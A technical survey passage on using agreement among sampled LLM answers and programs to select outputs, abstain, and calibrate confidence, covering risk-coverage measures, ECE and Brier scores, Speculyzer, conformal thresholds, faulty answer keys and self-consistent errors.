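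Selection can succeed even when the clusters are inaccurate. On LiveCodeBench, Cho and colleagues compared SEP with and without the limits on valid inputs given in the problem statements. Adding those limits to the search raised its accuracy in judging whether two programs were equivalent from 0.721 to 0.866, but the share of problems solved rose only from 0.646 to 0.647. Selection only requires the correct cluster to be the largest, so an estimate of solvability based on the cluster's size would be more sensitive to such errors.

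A selector can also have a high recovery rate when most of its outputs are wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B on LiveCodeBench, SEP solved 25.6% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for random choice and 27.4% for the oracle. Its recovery rate was 88%, but it failed on about three problems in four. On nearly all of those, none of the ten programs was correct, so a better selector would hardly have helped, but abstaining would have avoided returning a wrong program.

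### Measuring an estimate

Li and colleagues define precision and recall over problems for a system that can abstain. The system returns its top-ranked program if that program's score reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise returns nothing. Precision is the share of returned programs that are correct. Recall is the number of correct programs returned divided by the number of problems with at least one correct sampled program.

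Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and produces at least one correct program for 70 of them. The selector ranks a correct program first on 60 of those 70.

| | No threshold | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered | 100 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 60 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 60/70 = 0.86 | 45/70 = 0.64 |
| Answer rate | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Error rate among answers | 0.40 | 0.10 |

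Even without a threshold, recall is below 1 because the selector chooses a wrong program on ten solvable problems. Low recall can therefore result from a threshold that is too strict or from poor selection. Recall also depends on the number of samples, since drawing more programs usually increases the number of problems that count as solvable.

Plotting the last two rows of the table against each other as the threshold is lowered gives the risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard names, coverage for the answer rate and selective risk for the error rate among answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error rate at fixed answer rates of 0.8 and 0.9. These figures are easier to use for someone who knows how many questions the system must answer.

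If the score is the majority share, the curve has a limited number of points. Ten samples allow only ten possible shares, and no threshold can separate problems on which all ten agree. If the samples are unanimous on 30% of problems, the system can answer either none of the problems or at least 30% of them, and any threshold that lets it answer some will include every error among the unanimous answers.

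Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If a system ranks ten answers by confidence and only one is wrong, moving the wrong answer from first to second lowers the average error rate over the ten possible cut-offs from 0.29 to 0.19, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers the average by only 0.01.

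They propose dividing the number of wrong answers returned by the total number of problems, including those on which the system abstains. The average for the same example is then 0.10 when the error is ranked first, 0.09 when it is second, and 0.01 when it is last, so each step down the ranking lowers the average by the same amount. The new measure changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the six datasets they tested. The choice of measure matters particularly for agreement, because its most confident errors are unanimous wrong answers.

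AUROC, in contrast, does not depend on how often the system is right. A system that is right on 10% of problems can have the same AUROC as one that is right on 90%, even though the second would be far more useful to a user.

Symbolic execution can support abstention as well as selection. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) drew five programs per LiveCodeBench problem from GPT-3.5, clustered them by behaviour, and rejected the top-ranked program if a variant of semantic entropy was too high. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of the tests. They chose the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where 81% of the decisions to accept or reject were right, compared with 37% when the decision used the model's token probabilities. The rule was cautious and rejected a correct program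 in 17.5% of cases.

Sharma and David give a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but the benchmark has only 831 problems, so a single mistake would be at least 0.12%. The 0.01 is probably a fraction, meaning 1%, which would also make their percentages add up to nearly 100. They also discarded some incorrect programs at random to balance the data. In ordinary use there would be more incorrect programs, so a larger share of the accepted programs would be wrong.

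### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna studied when to trust a majority vote, a decision that depends on judging solvability. Voting made both small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, less accurate on most GPQA Diamond questions. Before analysing 151 of the 198 questions, Bahuguna predicted that this would happen on at least a third of questions. In that subset, it happened on more than a third for both models.

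Knowing which questions to vote on could improve accuracy. Always voting over 64 samples gave an accuracy of 0.369 for Qwen and 0.313 for Llama. Using the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, raised these to 0.486 and 0.440. These upper bounds are somewhat too high because the same samples determined both the number of votes and the score, but a check on separate samples suggested that most of the potential gain was real.

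Two rules that needed no answer key failed to achieve it. The first drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost the same as always voting, but it used about a third fewer samples. Bahuguna tried 22 settings of this rule, and none was meaningfully more accurate than always voting.

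The second rule accepted the most common of four answers if the average entropy of the tokens was low. It did no better, and Bahuguna traces the problem to averaging. A response had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

The design of these rules also limits what they could gain. Both return the most common answer, whether from a few samples or from 64. If a wrong answer is by far the most common, it will usually be returned with either number of samples. Taking a single sample would do better on such a question because it has some chance of being right, but neither rule ever does that.

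A more direct test is whether the majority answer is more often correct when more samples agree on it.

| Majority share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority correct | Llama: questions | Llama: majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

If Qwen answered only the questions in the top group, it would answer 30% of all questions, and its error rate would fall from 63% to 47%. Agreement carries some information here, but the error rate is still high. For Llama, the same threshold would leave the error rate at about 70%. Llama's top group looks slightly worse than its bottom one, but with only 35 questions the difference could easily be chance.

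These results come from models that performed poorly on the benchmark. Llama's single-sample accuracy was 0.273, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The wrong options are also designed to be plausible, which makes samples more likely to agree on them. The study therefore doesn't show that agreement would fail for a stronger model or on open-ended questions.

Using only Qwen, Bahuguna also tested a per-sample signal, the gap between the log-probability of the chosen option letter and that of the best alternative. Across all questions, the gap exceeded 10 (odds of about 22,000 to 1) for 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones. This difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically had a gap above 20. The gap therefore gives a little information about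 which questions the model is likely to get right, but no detectable help in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

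## How is agreement calibrated against known answers?

The same level of agreement can correspond to different accuracies in different models, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B showed. The majority share therefore can't be read directly as the probability that the majority answer is correct. To estimate that probability, an evaluator uses problems with known answers and counts how often the majority answer is correct at each level of agreement.

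### Measures of calibration

In an invented example, a model answers 100 problems with ten samples each, and the majority share takes only four values.

| Majority share | Problems | Majority correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against the agreement share, so the points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 fall below the diagonal because accuracy is lower than the share, and the point for 0.8 lies slightly above it. Real data has more distinct shares, so evaluators group similar ones into bins.

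*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) summarises the diagram with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of problems in each bin:

0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (s − y)², where s is the share and y is 1 if the majority answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a share of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the total, and a unanimous wrong answer adds 1. The Brier score in the example is 0.156. Lower is better for both measures.

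The model is right on 68 of the 100 problems, so assigning 0.68 to every problem would give an ECE of zero but wouldn't help an evaluator decide which problems to answer. This flaw would show up in the Brier score, which would rise to 0.218. Replacing each share with the accuracy in its row also gives an ECE of zero on these problems, but it lowers the Brier score to 0.143. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside both measures because a score can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

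ECE is also too high when there are few problems. With 20 problems in a bin, the observed accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.11, so even a perfectly calibrated share would have an ECE of about 0.05 in this example. The four unanimous wrong answers are better evidence of miscalibration, because answers with a calibrated score of 1.0 are never wrong.

The evaluator must also decide what event the probability refers to. Someone who can check two candidate answers wants to know the chance that either is right. If a question has only one right answer and the two leading shares are 0.5 and 0.3, the natural estimate is their sum, 0.8. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) computes an ECE for sets of answers by comparing the summed confidence in a set with how often it contains a correct answer.

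In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) measured how well raw agreement was calibrated for nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They took one response per question and calculated the share of 100 further samples that gave the same answer. The expected calibration error of this share averaged 0.037 on two mathematics datasets and 0.144 on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, the share was therefore close to the probability that the answer was correct, without any adjustment.

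### When agreement equals accuracy

Pairwise agreement gives the average success rate exactly, without an answer key, if the model's answer probabilities are calibrated. This means that, for any q, among all combinations of a problem and an answer that a sample gives with probability q, the answer is right in a fraction q of them.

Each combination contributes q² to pairwise agreement, since two samples must both give the answer. It contributes q to the success rate if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Among combinations with the same q, a fraction q are right, so the average contribution to the success rate is q × q, which is also q². Adding up the contributions and averaging over problems gives

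average success rate = average pairwise agreement.

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, giving one answer with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3 on each. If the condition holds, the likelier answer is right on seven questions and the other is right on three. The average success rate is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which equals the agreement, 0.7² + 0.3².

The equality holds only for the average. On each of the ten questions the agreement is 0.58, but the success rate is either 0.7 or 0.3. For a single question, the more useful consequence is that any answer with a probability above one half must be the most likely answer, and it is right with exactly that probability.

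In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain why image classifiers trained on the same data disagreed with each other about as often as they were wrong. They had trained networks from different random starting weights on the same 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The networks were wrong on 33.7% of the test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%, though the disagreement could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal if the ensemble of networks is calibrated, and that otherwise they differ by no more than a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. For these networks, the difference was 0.030 and the limit was 0.098.

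They also note that the result applies to a single network if its predictions are drawn at random according to its output probabilities. Sampling answers from a language model draws predictions in this way, and the argument above doesn't require different problems to share the same possible answers.

The condition often fails for programs. In experiments by Valentin and colleagues, sampled programs disagreed much less often than they were wrong. If the condition had held, the two rates would have been equal.

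Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof and object that the method is circular. Checking whether a model meets the condition on a new set of problems requires labels, and anyone with those labels could measure the error directly. When the condition fails, agreement can differ greatly from the success rate. In one of their examples, class A is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. The model's agreement is then 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, while its success rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

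Calibration checked on one set of data may not carry over to another. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error rose as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more, and it was higher still on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. So calibration is least dependable where an estimate of error matters most. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, but think calibration may be a fair assumption when the test data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal also found that the classifiers' error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration measures do not explain.

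Zollo and colleagues separate what one can check without labels from what one cannot. Let C be the reported confidence, S the probability that another sample gives the same answer, and Z equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Among answers with the same C, the calibration error is at most

|average of S − C| + |average of Z − S|.

More sampling can reduce the first term, but measuring the second takes correct answers.

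They use this to estimate confidence with fewer samples. For each of a few hundred unlabelled questions, they draw two responses and record whether the answers match. Pooled together, these records are enough to fit a function that predicts agreement from a single response. The function's average ECE was 0.083, slightly better than the 0.090 obtained by drawing 100 samples for every question. But its AUROC was only 0.685, compared with 0.836 for the 100-sample method, so it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

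### Speculyzer

For programs, an evaluator can calibrate several kinds of agreement together. Speculyzer, the estimator by Li and colleagues, combines agreement among programs with agreement between programs and generated tests, and learns from labelled problems how much weight each deserves. For every problem, a language model writes 100 programs. It also produces 100 samples of input-output tests, which yield about 340 different tests on average, and 100 logical relations. Speculyzer then runs each program against every test and relation, and computes the following features:

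- the fraction of input-output tests that the program passes
- the fraction of logical relations that it passes on a few generated inputs
- the number of sampled programs with the same pattern of passes and failures, counted separately for tests and relations
- the program's rank among the 100 on each of these features
- the log-probability that the model assigned to the program's text, divided by its length.

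A logistic regression turns the features into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …))),

where each φ is a feature and each θ is a learned weight. Li and colleagues chose the weights that made the results of the hidden tests most likely. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and scores each part with weights fitted to the other four, so the estimator could not memorise the answers it was predicting.

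Speculyzer's probabilities roughly matched the observed success rates in a reliability diagram, while the length-adjusted probability of the program's text was much less well calibrated. Li and colleagues don't report expected calibration error (ECE), which makes this result hard to compare with others.

They report that on HumanEval with the larger model, recall was 93.4% without a threshold. A threshold that raised precision to 90% reduced recall only to 90.7%, and a stricter one raised precision to 100% but reduced recall to 44.4%. The stricter threshold accepted about 67 programs, all correct, so the true error rate could still be around 4% at the 95% confidence level. The results on MBPP were weaker, as the table shows for the same model. In the table, "area" means the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

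| Predicates used | HumanEval: area | HumanEval: recall at 90% precision | MBPP: area | MBPP: recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and relations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Tests only | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Relations only | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0 |
| None (all programs score the same) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

Some HumanEval descriptions include worked examples, which give the model a few correct tests. MBPP descriptions have none, so they are closer to an ordinary request in plain English. With the smaller model, adding relations to the tests lowered recall at 90% precision from 0.33 to 0.28 on HumanEval and from 0.25 to 0.18 on MBPP. Extra evidence from a weak model may therefore reduce recall when a user needs high precision.

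A calibrated probability can also be used to choose a program. The next table shows the percentage of problems each method solves when it picks one of 100 programs.

| Benchmark and model | Random | CodeT | Speculyzer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, larger | 37.5 | 74.8 | 85.7 | 92.1 |
| HumanEval, smaller | 25.0 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 81.1 |
| MBPP, larger | 44.6 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 84.8 |
| MBPP, smaller | 35.6 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 78.9 |

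Speculyzer did better than CodeT in all four cases, by 10.9 percentage points in the first but by only 0.2 in the last. The CodeT score of 74.8 is higher than the 65.8 that Chen and colleagues obtained, probably because the prompts here kept the worked examples that they removed. CodeT has no weights to fit, so it needs no labelled problems.

Speculyzer's advantage on HumanEval depended on having labelled problems from HumanEval. When its weights were fitted to MBPP instead, its pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 0.86 to 0.76, hardly better than CodeT, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.91 to 0.77. When the weights were fitted to HumanEval and tested on MBPP, pass@1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.68 and the area from 0.74 to 0.71. The ten-point fall on HumanEval is substantial, given that both benchmarks are sets of short Python exercises, though Li and colleagues describe the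 results as similar and take them as a sign that the weights generalise. They do not report whether the probabilities stayed calibrated.

They also used the estimator to build a cascade of two models. The smaller model attempts every problem, and the larger model gets only those that Speculyzer predicts the smaller one cannot solve. This roughly halved the number of queries to the larger model while solving about as many problems. If the smaller model costs s per problem, including sampling its programs and tests, and the larger one costs L, a cascade that passes on a fraction f of the problems costs s + fL per problem. With f = 0.5, it saves money over using the larger model alone only if s is less than L/2.

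These experiments used two of OpenAI's Codex models in 2022 and 2023, although Li and colleagues also presented the work at a conference workshop in 2025. Later studies have tested parts of the idea on newer models. Bouchard and colleagues used functional equivalence to predict correctness for recent models from OpenAI and Google. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calibrated cluster sizes on open code models from 2023 and 2024.

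### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose a user wants at most 10% of returned answers to be wrong. In the invented example, returning only unanimous answers gives 4 errors in 40, which is exactly 10%. But with only 40 answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is 21%. Even if every unanimous answer were correct, it would take 29 of them to rule out an error rate above 10% at the same confidence level. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that uses such upper limits to choose thresholds for question answering.

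Trying many thresholds on the same problems can also make a threshold look more reliable than it is. If the true error rate were 12% at every threshold, the observed rate would still vary around 12% from one threshold to the next, and a search for one with an observed rate under 10% would often succeed by luck.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in a published method. For a target error rate α, the method keeps a running total that rises by 1 − α for each wrong answer returned and falls by α for each correct one. It then chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the total low enough. Because the total can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, the method tends to choose a threshold where the total is low by chance. The paper constructs an exact case in which the true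 error rate exceeds the target.

Their repair starts from a strict threshold, shown on a separate set of labelled problems to keep the error rate below the target by some margin, and limits how far the search can loosen it. Suppose the target is 10% and the strict threshold returns 40% of answers with an error rate of 5%. With 999 further labelled problems, their less conservative formula allows the search to accept at most 20 more of those problems. The margin depends on both the error rate and the share of answers returned, so a very accurate threshold that returns almost nothing leaves little margin. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled problems, so the error rate at a particular threshold can still exceed the target.

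Conformal methods use labelled problems in a similar way. They assume that the labelled problems and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, but assume nothing about how the model works. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses conformal methods to set the level of similarity among sampled answers below which the model abstains, with a bound on the error rate.

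Another version returns a set of answers. For each of 99 labelled questions, an evaluator ranks the sampled answers by how often they occur and notes the rank of the correct one. If the correct answer is among the top three on at least 90 of the questions, returning the top three on a new question will include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. But if the model never produces the correct answer on 15 of the 99, even returning every sampled answer cannot reach 90%. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) warns against removing such questions from the labelled set, because the remaining ones would no longer resemble the questions the system will face. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses the share of unsolvable questions to cap how often the set can contain a right answer, and its method abstains where the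 guarantee would otherwise fail.

Zhou and colleagues set thresholds for whole programming tasks. They want to refuse a task if the probability that k sampled programs are all wrong (1 − pass@k) exceeds a tolerance α. Their system writes 64 programs and 64 tests per task and, as in functional clustering, refuses the task if no cluster is large enough. To choose the minimum cluster size, they run a statistical test on each candidate size, using tasks with known tests and correcting for the number of candidates. They keep only sizes whose risk is below α with 90% confidence.

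With k = 3 and α = 0.2, the method had to refuse about 30% of MBPP tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while a threshold based on token probabilities had to refuse over 80%. The guarantee covers only the average risk over all tasks, with refused tasks counted as zero risk. If the system refuses 30% of tasks, the failure probability on the rest could average 0.28 and the overall average would still be below 0.2.

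*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) gives a rule for controlling the error rate among the programs the system returns, which is closer to what a user cares about. The rule keeps this rate below a chosen limit with high probability over the choice of labelled problems.

A user needs labelled tasks to find out what accuracy to expect from a given agreement threshold, such as eight runs out of ten, although *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) suggests that labels may be unnecessary. It ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and accepted an answer only if enough runs agreed, varying the required number from two to ten. The trade-off between accuracy and the share of tasks answered closely followed that of a conformal method calibrated on 70% of the tasks. The two should nearly match anyway, because both methods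 apply a threshold to the same agreement score.

### When the problems change

All of these guarantees fail if the new problems differ from the labelled ones in a way that affects accuracy. Suppose unanimous answers are right 95% of the time on ordinary problems but only 40% of the time on problems with a common trap. If traps make up 10% of the unanimous cases in the labelled set, the evaluator will measure about 90% accuracy. If they make up half of the unanimous cases in use, accuracy will be about 68%, even though the model hasn't changed.

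Zhou and colleagues tested such a change by calibrating on MBPP and testing on HumanEval. They measured precision as the share of refused tasks that the model was unlikely to solve.

| Model | Calibrated on HumanEval | Calibrated on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.3% | 40.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61.4% | 72.1% |

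They report no significant decline in performance. That is fair for three of the models, but more than half of Qwen2.5-Coder's refusals were mistaken after the change.

Recalibrating a score on one set of problems can make it less well calibrated on another. Zollo and colleagues adjusted token probabilities using agreement among samples, which reduced the ECE to 0.045 when the questions came from a single dataset. When they made the adjustment on one mathematics dataset and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the unadjusted probabilities. They also learned a new score from the model's internal state, and its ECE rose from 0.046 within one dataset to 0.095 across datasets. The share of 100 samples that agree on an answer, which isn't fitted to any data, kept an ECE of about 0.035.

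Changing the number of samples, the temperature or the test inputs can have the same effect as changing the problems, because each affects the majority share.

### Faulty ground truth

Calibration also depends on the answer key being right. Let f be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and g the probability that it rejects a right one. If the true accuracy at some level of agreement is a, the evaluator will observe

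a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f.

With f = 0.20 and g = 0.05, a true accuracy of 0.20 appears as 0.35, 0.80 appears as 0.80, and 0.95 appears as 0.91. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy might not notice that low agreement seems more reliable than it is and high agreement seems less reliable. If f and g are known and are the same at every level of agreement, subtracting f from the observed accuracy and dividing by 1 − f − g gives the true accuracy. In practice, f and g probably vary with agreement, because a mistake that many samples share may also be one that the test writers overlooked.

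Small test suites raise f. MBPP has three tests per task and, according to Zhou and colleagues, HumanEval has five to ten. If the tests were random inputs, passing all three would show with 95% confidence only that a program fails on at most 63% of inputs. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores fell when researchers added tests. They therefore use fuzzing, which automatically generates many inputs to test a program, and count a program as correct only if the results show with high confidence that it would pass nearly all such tests.

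A few tests may still be better evidence than this calculation suggests. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, measured 700 programs written by a language model for 70 tasks and found that most were either right on every instance or wrong on every one. Suppose half of all programs are perfect, 40% always fail, and 10% are right on 80% of inputs. A program that passes three random tests is then perfect with probability

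0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8³) ≈ 0.91.

Prompts that a language model carries out directly were nearly right much more often than programs were, so three passes were weaker evidence about them. But Zheng and colleagues judged each program on only about 100 instances, so a program that fails only on a rare edge case would have looked perfect.

Ambiguous tasks can raise g. In the MBPP task about the maximum of a mixed list, for example, all the sampled programs shared a reasonable reading that is wrong according to the answer key. The evaluator would then judge unanimous agreement to be less reliable than if the tasks were clear. Whether that judgment is mistaken depends on the user, because someone who writes equally vague requests will also sometimes get a program that does something other than what they meant.

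Gaps in the task description can also distort the agreement score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of three correct programs for the Fibonacci sequence. Given a negative number, which the task doesn't mention, one raises an error, another returns 0, and the third calls itself until it crashes. A test with a negative input puts them in three clusters, and the system may refuse a task that the model can solve. Zhou and colleagues discard tests that make many programs crash or that produce very varied outputs. On HumanEval, this raised the precision of refusals for Qwen2.5-Coder from 44% to 73%. The filter could also hide real errors, because a difficult but valid input can produce many different outputs and be discarded.

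Wrong references can cause both kinds of error, and they are common in some datasets, such as the competitive-programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked. They also limit how strict a threshold can be. If the answer key wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at every level of agreement, even a perfect system will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and a method that must guarantee an error rate of at most 2% will return no answers.

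Unanimous answers that the key rejects are a good place to look for these faults, because in each case either all the samples share a mistake or the key is wrong. The invented example has only four, so the evaluator can check them by hand. But correcting only those would bias the result upwards, so the evaluator should also check some of the 36 unanimous answers that the key accepted.

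## When do samples agree on a wrong answer?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample a self-consistent error. They first generate a response by always taking the most probable token, then draw 15 samples. They count the error as self-consistent if the response is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same thing.

With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. For other errors, the AUROC was 0.88.

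The fall in AUROC follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Unanimous samples have zero entropy, so such an error can never have higher entropy than a correct answer, and it ties only when the correct answer's samples are also unanimous. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it equals half the share of correct answers with zero entropy and cannot exceed 0.5. If the entropy comes from the same 15 samples, an AUROC of 0.46 means that the samples were also unanimous for 92% of the correct answers.

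The frequency of these errors matters more to a user. Tan and colleagues found that it stays about the same or rises as models get larger, and they left the causes to later work.

### An audit of 265,000 samples

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts a correct majority on two hard benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and AIME (a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999). Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Several participants usually ran the same question, which gave 5,300 sets of 50 samples.

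Ding compared twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. In all twelve, the majority share was positively correlated with whether the majority answer was correct, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the results for GPQA. GPT-4.1-mini appeared in three comparisons with direct prompts, so its row gives ranges.

| Model and prompt | Majority correct, all results | Results with a share of at least 0.8 | Majority wrong among those |
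|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, direct | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct | 51–52% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, keeping only the results with at least 80% agreement lowered the error rate only slightly, from 52% to 48%. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step prompts, the same rule lowered it from 42% to 28%. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did but were no more accurate, so their higher agreement did not indicate greater ability.

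Many of these errors occurred regardless of who wrote the prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the samples correct. Ding notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some of these cases may not be model errors.

Ding also simulated a cascade that uses agreement to decide which questions to pass from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. Its best accuracy on GPQA was 36%, compared with 34% for passing on questions at random and 40% for always using GPT-4.1-mini. The cascade did worse than GPT-4.1-mini alone because it sent the questions with low agreement to GPT-4.1, which was no better at answering them.

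These figures are approximate because participants may have shared code, their prompts differed, and nobody recorded the model versions or dates. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with recorded model versions from April 2025, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average majority share, 0.89 against 0.82, although both models were right on 48% of the questions. The difference between their correlations was too small to distinguish from chance.

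A smaller check covered three Claude models with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, but its majority answer was right on 58% of 48 GPQA questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% were wrong for Opus, 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ding calls this check exploratory. It was run without control over the temperature, and the difference in accuracy between Opus and Sonnet is about two questions.

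### Switching reasoning on and off

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini differ in size, training and probably much else, so comparing them cannot show why one repeats its errors more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead compares Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each with itself. A setting in the prompt template controls whether these models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the weights are the same either way. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6 on MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options.

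To measure how much the errors coincide, Althoubi uses a collision index. If n samples for a problem are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

This is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random without replacement, give the same answer. Suppose that of eight samples for the round-table question, two are correct, four give 480, one gives 120 and one gives 600. Then n is 6, and the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If the six wrong samples were split evenly among three answers, the index would be 0.2, and if all six gave 480, it would be 1. The formula leaves out correct samples, so the index measures how the errors are spread, regardless of how many there are.

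The table gives the average index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

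Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 1,024. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance.

Reasoning makes the model more accurate, so another possible explanation is that the problems it still gets wrong are a different and harder set. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 25 problems with reasoning and on 117 without it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

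Voting works best when errors scatter, so it may help less with reasoning on, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which the spread of errors can matter. If more than half of the samples are correct, the right answer wins regardless of how the errors are distributed. Reasoning reduced the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Some of those problems have no correct sample, so voting cannot solve them.

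Althoubi looked at the net effect across eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model. The other four were two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, which reasons, and two sizes of Gemma 3, which does not. On problems where only a minority of samples were correct, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the non-reasoning models. This fits the idea that concentrated errors make voting less effective, but the difference could be due to chance. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

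Giving more weight to samples with higher confidence scores did not help either. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this, based on signals such as token probabilities and response length, with eight models on five benchmarks. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Before the correction, five passed the usual 5% significance test, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

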